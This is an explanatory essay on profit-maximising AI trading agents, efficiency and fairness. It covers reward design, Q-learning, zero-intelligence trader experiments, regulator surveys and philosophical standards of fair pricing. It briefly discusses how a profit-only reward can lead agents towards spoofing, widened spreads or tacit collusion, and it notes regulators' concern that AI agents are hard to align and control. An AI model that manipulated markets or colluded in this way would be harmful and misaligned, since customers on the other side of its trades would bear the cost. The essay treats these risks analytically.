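# Can profit-maximising AI agents be given fairness values? Efficiency and fairness in learned trading behaviour

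## Trading agents and what they are trained to do

A trading agent is a program that chooses and places orders, or sets prices, without a person approving each one. Such programs trade shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives on electronic exchanges. The firm that owns an agent gives it an objective function, the quantity it is trained or instructed to maximise, which in trading is nearly always some version of profit. Defenders point out that traders pursuing profit tend to make markets more efficient, because their orders carry information into prices and bring buyers and sellers together. Critics answer that an objective based only on profit does not account for fairness.

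### The order book

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a running list of the prices at which people and programs have offered to trade. Suppose the book for one company's shares looks like this:

| Side | Price | Shares on offer or wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | £10.03 | 500 |
| Sell | £10.02 | 300 |
| Buy | £10.00 | 200 |
| Buy | £9.99 | 400 |

The highest price any buyer offers, £10.00, is the best bid. The lowest price any seller will accept, £10.02, is the best ask, and the 2p between them is the spread. All four entries are limit orders, which set a price and stay open for someone to accept. A market order sets no price and trades immediately against the best orders in the book. A market order to buy 400 shares would take all 300 at £10.02 and another 100 at £10.03, for a total of £4,009, and £10.03 would become the new best ask. Large orders therefore move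 the price against the trader who sends them, an effect called price impact.

Traders can also cancel orders. If someone posts a limit order to buy 1,000 shares at £10.01, everyone watching the book sees a new best bid and what looks like strong demand. The trader can withdraw the order, usually at little or no cost, until someone else accepts it. Cancelling is not suspect in itself, since traders need to revise their prices when news arrives. But a program that infers demand from the book may have acted on the order before it is withdrawn.

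A market maker is a firm that keeps a buy order and a sell order in the book at the same time and earns the spread between them. If it buys at £10.00 and sells at £10.02, it earns 2p a share in return for standing ready to trade and for the risk of dealing with someone better informed. An arbitrageur looks for the same asset at two different prices. If a second exchange has a best bid of £10.05 for these shares, the arbitrageur buys on the first exchange at £10.02, sells on the second at £10.05 and keeps 3p a share less fees, which pulls the two prices together. A retail investor is a private individual who trades their own savings, often with market orders through a broker, buying at the ask and selling at the bid. Such investors pay the market maker's 2p. If every market maker quoted £9.99 and £10.03 instead, an investor who bought and then sold would lose 4p a share, even though nothing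 about the company had changed.

### How an agent learns to trade

Early trading programs followed fixed rules. Many newer ones use reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training that makes actions more likely if they lead to higher reward. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, which might include current prices, their recent movements and the agent's own holdings. It then takes an action, such as posting an order, cancelling one or doing nothing. Separate code calculates a reward, a single number, from what happened and sends it to the agent. The agent's policy, or strategy, is its learned rule for choosing an action in each state.

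Agents are trained to maximise the discounted return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a £10 reward counts as £10 if it arrives now, £9 one step later and £8.10 two steps later. Training includes future rewards because a purchase costs money now and pays off later, so choosing the largest immediate reward at every step would be a poor policy.

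The best-known method is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989. According to Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, most research on reinforcement learning in economics and finance still uses its simplest form, in which the program keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. The entry Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the program moves the entry part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

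Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and the "max" term is the highest entry among the actions a′ open to the agent in that state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and the entry for buying after a small fall in price is £2.00. The agent buys and pays £1 in costs, so r is −£1, and it arrives in a state whose best entry is £5. The new evidence comes to −1 + 0.9 × 5, or £3.50, which is £1.50 above the old estimate. The entry rises by a tenth of that gap, to £2.15. After many such steps, the agent's policy is to pick the action with the highest entry. During training it must sometimes pick other actions at random, which researchers call exploration, because it can only find out what an action earns by trying it.

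Prices and portfolio sizes vary continuously, so a table represents them poorly. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. Gufler and colleagues trained such agents in a simulated market, where they calibrated the demand for shares on data for ten American companies. Each agent divided its money between one share and a riskless asset, using signals such as the company's profitability, and its objective was the return over a single period. The agents were not told how prices form, but they learned to buy more when the signals pointed to higher returns. They also learned to put a smaller proportion of their wealth into the share as they grew richer, because a big trader's orders move the price more.

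The agents learned this imperfectly. When many traded at once, each agent's exploratory orders added noise to the prices the others were learning from, and the larger agents cut back less than a fully informed trader would have. Still, they had not been given a rule about price impact, and learned one because it increased their profits.

### What the reward leaves out

A typical reward for a trading agent has two terms, and sometimes a third:

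reward = realised profit − transaction cost − λ × risk

Realised profit is the money made on completed trades. Transaction cost covers fees and what the agent loses by crossing the spread. The risk term measures something like the swings in the value of the agent's holdings, and the designer sets λ to reflect how much the firm dislikes such swings. An agent with this term pursues risk-adjusted return, which is profit discounted for the variability or danger taken on to earn it. If the agent makes £500, pays £60 in costs and has a risk score of 200 with λ at 0.5, its reward is £340.

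These terms all describe the position of the agent's owner and leave out the retail investor on the other side of the trade. Customers can still affect the reward. If a market maker quotes a spread of 50p, nobody will trade with it, its profit will fall to nothing, and training will push it towards prices that customers accept. But whether customers were misled, or paid more than they would have in a more competitive market, affects the reward only if it affects the profit.

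Some ways of earning that profit have names. Market manipulation is trading meant to create a false or misleading picture of supply, demand or price. Spoofing is placing orders while intending to cancel them before they execute. The bid for 1,000 shares at £10.01 would be spoofing if the bidder never meant to buy. Tacit collusion is keeping profits above the competitive level without agreement or communication, as when each market maker keeps to the 4p spread because it has found that undercutting sets off a price war.

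### What the designer chooses and what the system works out

Trading agents differ in how much of their behaviour the designer decides in advance. With hand-written rules, the designer decides nearly all of it. For example, a programmer might write a rule to buy on one exchange and sell on another whenever the price on the first is at least 3p lower. If the rule is unfair to someone, another person can find it by reading the code.

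The designer of a reinforcement learner chooses the reward, the information in the state, the possible actions and the real or simulated market used for training, and the agent learns a policy. The other choices can matter as much as the reward. Gufler and colleagues wanted to study learning without collusion, so they left out of the state anything that depended on past trading decisions. Their agents were still trained to maximise returns, but they could not use strategies that require a record of rivals' earlier actions, such as punishing a rival for undercutting.

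A language-model agent is built around a large language model, which learned to produce text by training on an enormous quantity of it. The model's developer has usually trained it further to follow instructions. The trading firm chooses the model, connects it to market data and a tool for sending orders, and writes a goal such as "manage this portfolio and maximise profit over the year". The model needs no trial and error in the market before it starts. It interprets the goal and chooses orders to serve it, drawing on tendencies from its earlier training, which the trading firm may not have influenced. The goal can also include an instruction such as "follow the exchange's rules", which nobody has to turn into a number. In a 2025 experiment that Gufler and colleagues cite, Lopez-Lira tested language models in several trading roles, including value investor and market maker.

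Trading agents that use learned tables behave differently from those that use language models. *Ex Machina* (Anand, 2026) describes a study that gave both kinds of artificial investor the same problem of whether to take money out of a mutual fund when the economic outlook and the other investors' choices are uncertain. The Q-learning investors coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. The language-model investors identified the structure of the problem but held different beliefs about it, so they were less coordinated and harder to predict. A finding about one kind of agent is therefore weak evidence about the other.

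Practitioners similarly distinguish both of these from older software. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members from banks, technology firms and universities asked whether AI-driven markets pose any risks that algorithmic trading did not already pose. Some pointed to non-determinism, since an AI system, unlike a traditional program, may give different outputs for the same input.

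### How much trading they do now

Trading by algorithm is already pervasive, as Gufler and colleagues note with reference to a 2020 report by the American securities regulator. Trading by AI systems with real discretion seems to be rare. The best official figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British finance. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. Of 196 firms that took part, 105 answered the detailed questions about AI agents:

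| What the firm's AI agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows. At most 9% of firms, or about nine out of 105, used agents to execute trades or planned to within a year. The 2% with broad autonomy is two firms.

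Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the survey results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. The respondents also included insurers and other firms whose main business is not trading. AI use was uneven, with the ten largest respondents accounting for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Because the survey percentages count firms rather than orders, the 9% figure would stay the same even if one very active firm placed more AI-chosen orders than all the others combined.

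JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report of 13 November 2026 summarised in Chinese by 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their local affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that 30% of respondents used agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with some independence) and that another 25% were running pilots. The uses included "some trading-related activities", which could mean anything from research notes to live orders.

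The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that AI agents have become more sophisticated and that recent incidents have shown how hard they are to align and control, both individually and in groups. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee considers their use still limited in the functions on which the financial system depends, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). To learn what autonomous trading might do, the Bank is running simulated markets with AI agents as portfolio managers in Project Logos, a joint project with the Bank for International Settlements. Even the authorities, who can ask firms for their records, are turning to simulation, which is the source of most of what is known about learned trading behaviour.

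They are concerned about what happens if firms hand over more discretion. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave as a member of the same committee, Hall (2024) considered how AI models could endanger financial stability. According to FIN.'s *BoE looks at AI and financial stability*, one of his two worries was that the incentives of "deep trading agents" could diverge from the public good. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector* reports that he has since called financial markets an obvious testing ground for balancing profit against the public good, partly because rules for human traders already exist.

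Can an agent that learns by itself how to maximise profit also have fairness built into its objective, and how much would that reduce efficiency? Or does fairness have to come from outside the agent, through market rules and the agent's owners?

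## What efficiency means and what it leaves open

The claim that profit-seeking agents make markets more efficient could mean several things, because economists use "efficient" in at least three ways and firms use it in another. None of these meanings is the same as profit.

### Four kinds of efficiency

An outcome is Pareto-efficient if nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Even a very unequal outcome can meet this standard. If one person owned everything, any change that helped the others would leave that person with less, so the outcome would be Pareto-efficient.

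Allocative efficiency is the share of all possible gains from trade that a market realises, whoever receives them. The gain from a trade is the difference between what the good is worth to the buyer and what it costs the seller to give it up. Suppose Ann values a good at 100 and Ben values it at 70. Carla and Dev each have one to sell, and giving it up would cost Carla 60 and Dev 90. If Ann buys from Carla, the gain is 40, and no other trade is worth making. If Ann buys from Dev and Ben buys from Carla, all four people can profit, but each trade produces a gain of only 10. The market then realises 20 of a possible 40, so its allocative efficiency is 50%. This outcome is not Pareto-efficient either, because Dev could buy Ben's unit for 80, leaving each of them better off by 10.

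Informational efficiency is the degree to which prices reflect what is known about an asset's value. If news makes a £10 share worth £12, an informationally efficient market moves the price to £12 quickly. A market can do this and still be bad at bringing buyers and sellers together. If every market maker offers to buy at £11.75 and sell at £12.25, the midpoint matches the share's value, but an investor willing to pay up to £12.20 won't buy.

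When a firm calls its trading efficient, it usually means it gets the same result for less money. The earlier market order for 400 shares cost £4,009, and an agent that waited for another seller at £10.02 would pay £4,008. The firm would save £1, but sellers would receive £1 less, so the total gain would not grow. Saving £1 of electricity would increase the total gain, because nobody else would lose that pound.

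### One gain, many prices

Profit is one trader's part of the gain. Take a seller whose cost is 60 and a buyer who values the good at 100. At a price of 61, the seller gains 1 and the buyer gains 39. At a price of 99, the seller gains 39 and the buyer gains 1. Both prices are equally efficient, as is every price in between, because the price is a transfer from one person to the other and cancels out of the total:

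(100 − price) + (price − 60) = 40

Allocative efficiency therefore measures how much a market adds to total welfare, not how the participants share it, as Sunder (2023) points out in *The importance of structural rationality*. *Exploring Narrative Economics* (2020) notes that people sometimes think of allocative efficiency as the "fairness" of a market. That would make a market where sellers took 39 of every 40 units of gain perfectly fair. Whether 61, 80 or 99 is the fair price is a separate question about how to divide the gain.

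The seller's trading agent earns a reward of 1 at the lower of these prices and 39 at the higher, so training pushes it towards 99 for as long as the buyer keeps accepting. The agent earns the same reward for a given profit whether or not the total gain rises too. If it finds a buyer whom nobody else had found, its profit and the total gain both rise. If it gets a better price for a trade that would have happened anyway, only its profit rises.

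### When self-interest leads to efficiency

Economists have a precise argument that self-interest can produce efficient outcomes, consisting of the two fundamental theorems of welfare economics. Both concern competitive equilibrium, in which prices have settled at levels where buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer.

According to the first theorem, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto-efficient if four conditions hold. No trader can have the market power to move prices, so each takes them as given. There can be no externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside the trade. Markets must be complete, so that people can trade everything they care about, including insurance against future events. Finally, there can be no relevant information gaps, such as a seller knowing about a defect that the buyer cannot see.

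Conversely, by the second theorem, any Pareto-efficient outcome can arise as a competitive equilibrium if someone first redistributes what people own. This requires further technical conditions, for example that production does not keep getting cheaper as firms grow. In principle, a government could choose the distribution it considers fair and leave the rest to the market. But neither an exchange nor a trading agent can redistribute traders' wealth before trading opens.

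An agent that is large or clever enough to move prices breaks the first condition. Suppose a single seller has two units, each costing 60, and there are only two buyers. Ann values one unit at 100 and Ben values one at 70, so the total gain is 50 if both buy. The seller must charge both the same price. It earns 18 by selling two units at 69, but 39 by selling one at 99. A profit-maximising seller therefore charges 99 and Ben doesn't buy, so the market realises 40 of the possible 50, or 80%. A rival seller would normally undercut that price, unless the two had learned to collude.

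Large traders on an exchange can cause a milder version of this loss. In Gufler and colleagues' simulation, the bigger agents held back to limit their price impact, which improved their returns. But a buyer who does this misses some worthwhile trades. An agent that misleads other traders about supply or demand also breaks the information condition.

The theorems also leave open how a market reaches equilibrium. Pennanen (2020), in *Efficient allocations in double auction markets*, modelled repeated auctions in which buyers and sellers both submit limit orders, and proved that their holdings converge to a Pareto-efficient allocation. His proof assumes nonstrategic bidding, meaning that traders do not misstate the prices they would accept in order to get a better deal, though they can often profit by doing so. Sunder cites a 1972 result by Leonid Hurwicz that people have an economic incentive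 to misreport what they want to buy and sell.

### Traders that bid at random

In 1993 Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder published an experiment that tested whether market efficiency comes mainly from traders' efforts to maximise profit. If it does, markets full of traders who make no such effort should perform badly. Sunder had been teaching a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University, where his students traded by hand and then wrote programs to trade for them. The students asked him for a program to compete against, and he and Gode wrote one whose strategy took up a single line of code.

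Each market had 12 traders, divided into buyers and sellers. Each buyer knew privately what each unit was worth to it, and each seller knew what each unit would cost. They traded in a continuous double auction, where buyers and sellers can post prices at any time and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes two versions of the programs, neither of which learned anything or looked at the market. The unconstrained version picked any price from 1 to 200 at random, even if trading at that price would lose money. The constrained version also picked prices at random, but a buyer never bid more than the unit was worth to it and a seller never asked for less than its cost. Gode and Sunder called this limit a budget constraint and named the programs "zero-intelligence" traders.

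They compared both versions with graduate business students in five markets with different supply and demand. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the average allocative efficiency, in per cent:

| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, unconstrained | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| Random, constrained | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
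| Students | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

The constrained random traders did better than the students in three of the five markets, though in two of those the difference was tiny. Sunder writes that he and Gode were sure there was a bug and spent months looking for it.

The rule that higher bids go first is part of the explanation. Suppose Ann and Ben each make one random bid between zero and what the good is worth to them, 100 and 70. Ann outbids Ben 65% of the time because her range is wider. Ben wins the other 35% of the time, and each win wastes 30, the difference between their values, so the average loss is 10.5. If Ben valued the good at only 20, each win would waste 80, but he would win just 10% of the time, so the average loss would be 8. Mistakes that waste a lot are therefore rare. In later work Gode and Sunder added market rules one at a time and calculated the lowest efficiency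 to expect from random traders. Making bids binding and giving priority to the best price raised that minimum from zero to 75%, according to Sunder, and letting sellers as well as buyers post prices raised it to 81%.

Gode and Sunder also measured how profits were spread, using a quantity called profit dispersion:

profit dispersion = √[ (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − πᵢ)² ]

Here n is the number of traders, aᵢ is what trader i earned, and πᵢ is what that trader would have earned in competitive equilibrium. If the equilibrium price is 80, the buyer and seller from the earlier example would each earn 20 in equilibrium. At a price of 61 or 99, each trader's profit differs from that by 19, so profit dispersion is 19 even though efficiency is 100%. Profits can be unequal even when dispersion is low, because the equilibrium may give one trader far more than another.

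Ladley reports that unconstrained random traders had much higher dispersion than constrained ones or people. Cliff (2021) notes in *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* that the constrained traders matched people on efficiency but did worse on dispersion. According to *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019), Gode and Sunder concluded that dispersion was a better marker of traders' intelligence than efficiency. In these markets, intelligence had little effect on the total gain and more effect on who received it.

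### What the critics dispute

*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) is the best-known reply. Cliff and Bruten accepted that market rules do much to produce high efficiency, but disputed Gode and Sunder's claim that random traders' prices converge on equilibrium. They showed that when supply and demand are asymmetric, the average price can be well away from equilibrium, by an amount that probability theory predicts. This affects how the gain is divided, because a price that is consistently too high moves money from buyers to sellers even if nearly all the worthwhile trades take place. Cliff and Bruten then built traders that still bid partly at random but raised or lowered their profit margins in response to the market. In some cases this simple learning cut profit dispersion to about a tenth of its former level.

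Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object to the phrase "budget constraint". An exchange can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because that value is private. The constraint is therefore an assumption that traders refuse to make a loss, and the poor results of the unconstrained traders suggest that efficiency depends on it. They are right, and this rules out the strongest reading of the experiment, in which market rules alone produce efficiency. But refusing losses is a much weaker requirement than maximising profit, and Sunder himself concluded in 2023 that a "weak pursuit of self-interest may be sufficient".

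The original design also helped the random traders by cancelling all other bids and asks after every trade, so everyone drew new prices and unlucky prices did not stay in the market for long. Real order books keep unfilled orders. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removed the cancellation rule and found that avoiding losses was no longer enough to make the market efficient. Learning, which had slightly reduced efficiency under the old rule, now raised it sharply. The figures of around 99% therefore do not apply to a modern exchange, where traders who learn may contribute a good deal to efficiency. The original result still shows that high efficiency can arise without any trader trying to maximise anything, so an efficient market is not by itself evidence that profit maximisation made it efficient.

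### When traders try to earn more

A profit-maximising agent has no reason to go on bidding at random. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman used reinforcement learning in simulated markets of zero-intelligence traders and found strategies that earned more.

The effect of such strategies on efficiency depends on how many traders use them. A 1990 tournament of 30 trading programs awarded prizes in proportion to profit. The winning program, by Todd Kaplan, let the others negotiate and took the deal once a bid and an ask were close together. But in later experiments, efficiency fell when programs like Kaplan's became the majority. They need other traders to post prices, so few trades take place if everyone waits.

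In *The Double Auction Market and Inequality*, Brewer and Ratan (2017) studied how these "snipers" affect the distribution of profit. They simulated markets of snipers and zero-intelligence traders, increasing the proportion of snipers. With few snipers, prices, efficiency and the spread of profits matched the predictions for competitive equilibrium. Beyond a certain proportion, efficiency fell well below the prediction and profits became more unequal than predicted. This shows that more profit-seeking can make a market both less efficient and more unequal, but because the snipers followed a fixed strategy, it does not establish what a learning agent would do.

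Trading programs can also make a market much more efficient. In *For Better or For Worse*, Asparouhova, Cai and colleagues (2022) ran six laboratory sessions in which people first traded by hand and then could also use a simple robot. The robot calculated what one more unit was worth to its owner and traded at that value plus or minus half of a spread the owner chose. With a value of 100 and a spread of 10, it would buy at 95 and sell at 105. The market realised 55% of the possible gains when people traded only by hand and 84% when robots were available. The worst third of manual traders benefited most, rising from 5% to 74% of the maximum gain.

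A wider spread can raise the owner's profit while reducing efficiency, because it brings in more money per trade but puts off some people who would have gained from trading. Asparouhova and colleagues' theory predicted that the owners on one side of the market would set the widest spread they could. The participants set narrower spreads than that, and the market lost less of the possible gain than predicted. An agent trained on profit would keep widening its spread until the profit it lost on missed trades exceeded the extra profit it made on the rest. How soon it reaches that point depends on whether competitors offer a better price.

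## What fairness in trading can mean

A market can realise every possible gain from trade at a price of 61, 80 or 99, so efficiency cannot settle which of those prices is fair. People who call a trade unfair usually have one of four standards in mind: how the trade came about, who ends up with how much, what the customer was used to paying, or whether one side took advantage of the other's weakness. Four cases help to tell these apart:

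- A firm pays to keep its computer inside the exchange's data centre, so that its orders arrive before its rivals' orders.
- A firm's analysts work out from published accounts that a £10 share is worth £12, and the firm buys from people who haven't noticed.
- A seller raises its price in an emergency, although its own costs have not changed.
- A seller charges each customer the most that customer will pay.

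### How the trade came about

Procedural fairness concerns how a trade comes about. It requires that everyone has access on the same terms and that nobody deceives or coerces anyone else. A trade that meets these conditions is fair, however unequal the profits.

Angel and McCabe (2010), in *Fairness in Financial Markets*, applied this standard to high-frequency trading, in which computers send and cancel orders within fractions of a second. Angel sent the paper to the American securities regulator, which had asked the public whether such traders had an unfair advantage. Light takes about five millionths of a second to travel a mile, so a firm whose computer is a mile from the exchange is that much slower than a firm whose computer is in the exchange's data centre. When both chase the same mispriced share, the slower firm gets nothing. Angel and McCabe concluded that this is procedurally fair,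 because exchanges sell space in their data centres to any firm at published prices. It would be unfair if an exchange turned some firms away.

Equal access can also mean something more demanding. In the 1990s, the American exchange Nasdaq built delays into its system so that investors all over the country would receive prices at the same moment. That gave everyone the same speed, whereas a data centre with published prices gives everyone the same chance to buy speed, which most private investors cannot afford. (Exchanges could also blunt the advantage by collecting orders and executing them in batches.)

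Lawful research passes easily, since anyone can read the published accounts. Shefrin and Statman (1992), in *Ethics, Fairness, Efficiency, and Financial Markets*, compare the popular idea of a fair market to a game of bridge, in which the better player may win but nobody may put a mirror behind another player's chair. An emergency price also passes if the seller states it openly and the buyer can walk away, but a desperate buyer may not be able to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), Thomas Aquinas had a similar worry, that people who borrow out of necessity do not fully consent to the interest they pay.

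Charging each customer the most they will pay is harder to judge. The seller may be honest, and every customer agrees to the price. But the customers do not get the same terms, so the practice violates equal access if that includes getting the same price.

### Entitlements that conflict

Shefrin and Statman define fairness as a claim to entitlements. They identify seven, which they use to explain American financial regulation:

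| Entitlement | What it gives a trader |
|---|---|
| Freedom from coercion | Nobody may force the trader into a deal or block one that both sides want |
| Freedom from misrepresentation | The trader can rely on whatever others choose to disclose |
| Equal information | Everyone has access to the same set of facts |
| Equal processing power | Everyone has at least a basic ability to make sense of those facts, or protection if they don't |
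| Freedom from impulse | The trader has protection from lapses of self-control, such as a cooling-off period |
| Efficient prices | The trader can deal at prices that seem correct |
| Equal bargaining power | Neither side is at a serious disadvantage in negotiating |

Strengthening one entitlement can weaken another. Shefrin and Statman give the example of a Californian law that requires home sellers to disclose known defects. Buyers gain equal information, but sellers lose some freedom from coercion, because the law compels them to reveal what they would rather not.

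Some entitlements also conflict with efficiency, while others may increase it. If a regulator bans the sale of very risky shares to the public, impulsive investors are safer, but some worthwhile companies can't raise money. The house law may make the market both fairer and more efficient. Buyers who can't tell good houses from bad ones will offer only what a bad house is worth, so the owners of good houses won't sell. Disclosure can bring those owners back. A ban on insider trading, meaning trading on a company's confidential information, both helps and harms efficiency. It reassures outsiders who might otherwise hesitate to trade, but it also weakens the incentive to produce new information and delays its effect on prices.

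Angel and McCabe checked high-frequency trading against the seven entitlements. They saw no conflict with the entitlements on misrepresentation or impulse, as long as the trader was not manipulating the market. Equal information and equal processing power were less clear, because the fast firms see prices slightly sooner and own computers that most investors cannot afford. But Angel and McCabe also ask whether it is fair that some investors can hire the best analysts, or that Warren Buffett has more skill than most people. Read literally, equal processing power would make the lawful research in the second case unfair, but Shefrin and Statman's version, which guarantees only a minimum level of competence, would not.

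### Who ends up with how much

Distributive fairness concerns the result of a trade. The most familiar version requires the buyer and seller to gain equally. If the seller's cost is 60 and the buyer values the good at 100, a price of 80 gives each a gain of 20.

Under this rule, customers who value the same good differently pay different prices. If Ann values the good at 100 and Ben at 70, as before, the same seller must charge her 80 and him 65 to split each gain equally. Equal shares and equal prices are therefore incompatible here, although both seem fair.

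The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme example, in which a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water that cost the seller almost nothing. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, 99.9% of the gain goes to the hiker. An equal split would require a price of about $500,000, which few people would call fairer.

Another version makes shares proportional to what each side contributes. Aristotle held that a just exchange is proportional, but it is hard to say how many pairs of shoes should be exchanged for a house. By this standard, the research firm can argue that its profit rewards its analysts' work. The owner of the faster connection also paid for its advantage, but it is less clear that getting orders in a few millionths of a second earlier contributes anything to the other traders.

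On a needs-based view, fairness depends on whether people get enough. Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder argue that it is unfair to profit from someone's unmet basic needs without ensuring that those needs are met. An emergency price that leaves poor customers without water would fail this test. But the test is little help in judging a bond trade between two hedge funds, since neither has basic needs at stake.

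The distributive case against fast trading depends on who gains from it. Lodhi's *High Frequency Trading (2)* cites a study which found that 31 high-frequency firms made over $29 million in one month from a single stock-index contract. Lodhi concludes that ordinary investors gain too little from cheaper trading to justify such concentrated profits, and that regulators should ban or severely restrict the practice.

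Angel and McCabe disagree with Lodhi. In the published version of *Fairness in Financial Markets*, they borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls and imagine people choosing the rules of the market without knowing whether they will be fast traders, private investors or people with no investments. Angel and McCabe believe that such people would allow firms to put computers in the data centre, because market makers and arbitrageurs improve the market for everyone. Lodhi could accept the thought experiment and still reject the conclusion, since the two sides disagree mainly about how much ordinary investors benefit.

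### What the customer was used to paying

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, instead asked the public what was fair. Between May 1984 and July 1985, they ran telephone surveys of randomly selected adults in Toronto and Vancouver, with equal numbers of men and women. Interviewers described something a business had done and asked whether it was completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. The researchers then combined the two favourable answers into one category and the two unfavourable answers into another. To compare two versions of a question, they put each version to a different group of people, so nobody could adjust one answer to match the other.

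In the best-known question, a hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of the 107 people asked, 82% said this was unfair. But in another question, 79% found it acceptable for a grocer to raise the retail price of lettuce by 30 cents a head after a local shortage had raised the wholesale cost by the same amount.

Kahneman and colleagues explain the difference with a principle of dual entitlement. Customers are entitled to the terms of a reference transaction, such as the price they paid last time or the usual market price. The firm is entitled to its reference profit, which is what it normally earns on that transaction. It may raise its price to protect that profit when its costs go up, but it may not raise its profit simply by imposing a loss on its customers. The shovel store did this, because each extra $5 it earned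 came directly from a customer.

The principle does not require prices to follow costs. When a factory's cost of making a table fell by $20, 53% of respondents found it acceptable to leave the price unchanged, since customers were no worse off than before. The principle also does not require equal shares. Suppose a shovel costs the store $10 and is worth $40 to someone who is snowed in. At $15 the store gains $5 and the customer gains $25, so raising the price to $20 makes the split more equal, but most respondents would still call the increase unfair.

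Respondents were even harsher on sellers who used what they knew about one person. In one example, a landlord learns that a tenant has taken a job very close to the house and is unlikely to move, so he raises the rent by $40 a month more than he had planned. Ninety-one percent of respondents called this unfair.

Two features of these results matter for trading. The first is an exception for goods that people can easily resell. Kahneman and colleagues observe that someone who sells shares for twice what they paid a month earlier attracts admiration and envy, not complaints. The buyer does not seem to have lost anything, because others would also pay a high price for the shares. But a private investor who pays a market maker's wider spread cannot resell the spread. Dual entitlement may therefore apply to what a market maker charges for its services even if it does not apply to the share price.

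Reference prices can also change. Kahneman and colleagues stress that a reference transaction counts because it is normal, not because it is just, and that terms people first resent can become normal in time. Herz and Taubinsky (2018), in *What Makes a Price Fair?*, likewise treat people's experience of a market as a reference point for judging fairness. If every market maker kept its spread at 4p for long enough, customers might stop thinking of 4p as unfair, even if competition would have brought it down to 2p.

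Kahneman and colleagues say that they describe opinion and make no claim about what is morally right. Their surveys also covered only two Canadian cities, four decades ago. A firm that wants its agent to follow these rules needs a further reason to think public opinion is the right guide.

### Taking advantage of weakness

To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of their vulnerability. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer pointed out that this need not leave the victim worse off than before, so he compared the deal with a fair deal rather than with no deal. The hiker who pays $1,000 for water is better off than with no water, but worse off than if the seller had charged a fair price.

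This requires a way to find the fair price. Wertheimer used the price that a competitive market would have produced, because in such a market no seller can charge a desperate buyer more. If several sellers had goods that cost them 60, competition would bring the price down to just above 60. A lone seller who charges Ann 99 is then taking nearly 39 more than the competitive price, even though Ann agrees to pay it and still gains 1.

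John Locke made a similar distinction in the seventeenth century. He thought a merchant could justly charge more for corn in Dunkirk during a famine than in Ostend, where there was none, provided that the buyers could afford it. His reason was that merchants need the gains from good markets to cover their losses in bad ones. But he thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally cost £100. The seller of the anchor raises the price for one person who can't refuse, instead of charging everyone the going rate as the corn merchant does.

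By this standard, an emergency price is fair if competing sellers would also have reached it. The Canadian respondents were stricter, since most objected to a higher price for shovels even though the snow had raised demand across the whole town. Using a faster connection or lawful research meets the competitive-price standard, as long as the people on the other side of the trade are not in special difficulty and can get a competitive price elsewhere.

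### Where the verdicts differ

The table uses equal shares as the example of distributive fairness.

| | Faster connection | Lawful research | Emergency price | The most each will pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural fairness | Fair if anyone can buy it | Fair | Fair if honest and uncoerced | Unfair if everyone must get the same terms |
| Equal shares | Unfair if the gain is a slower trader's loss | Unfair | Fair up to an equal split | Unfair |
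| Reference transaction | Fair if customers' terms don't get worse | Fair | Unfair unless costs have risen | Unfair |
| Non-exploitation | Fair | Fair | Fair at a competitive price | Unfair above a competitive price |

Lawful research is acceptable under every standard except equal shares, which would leave people little reason to do it. The standards differ most on emergencies.

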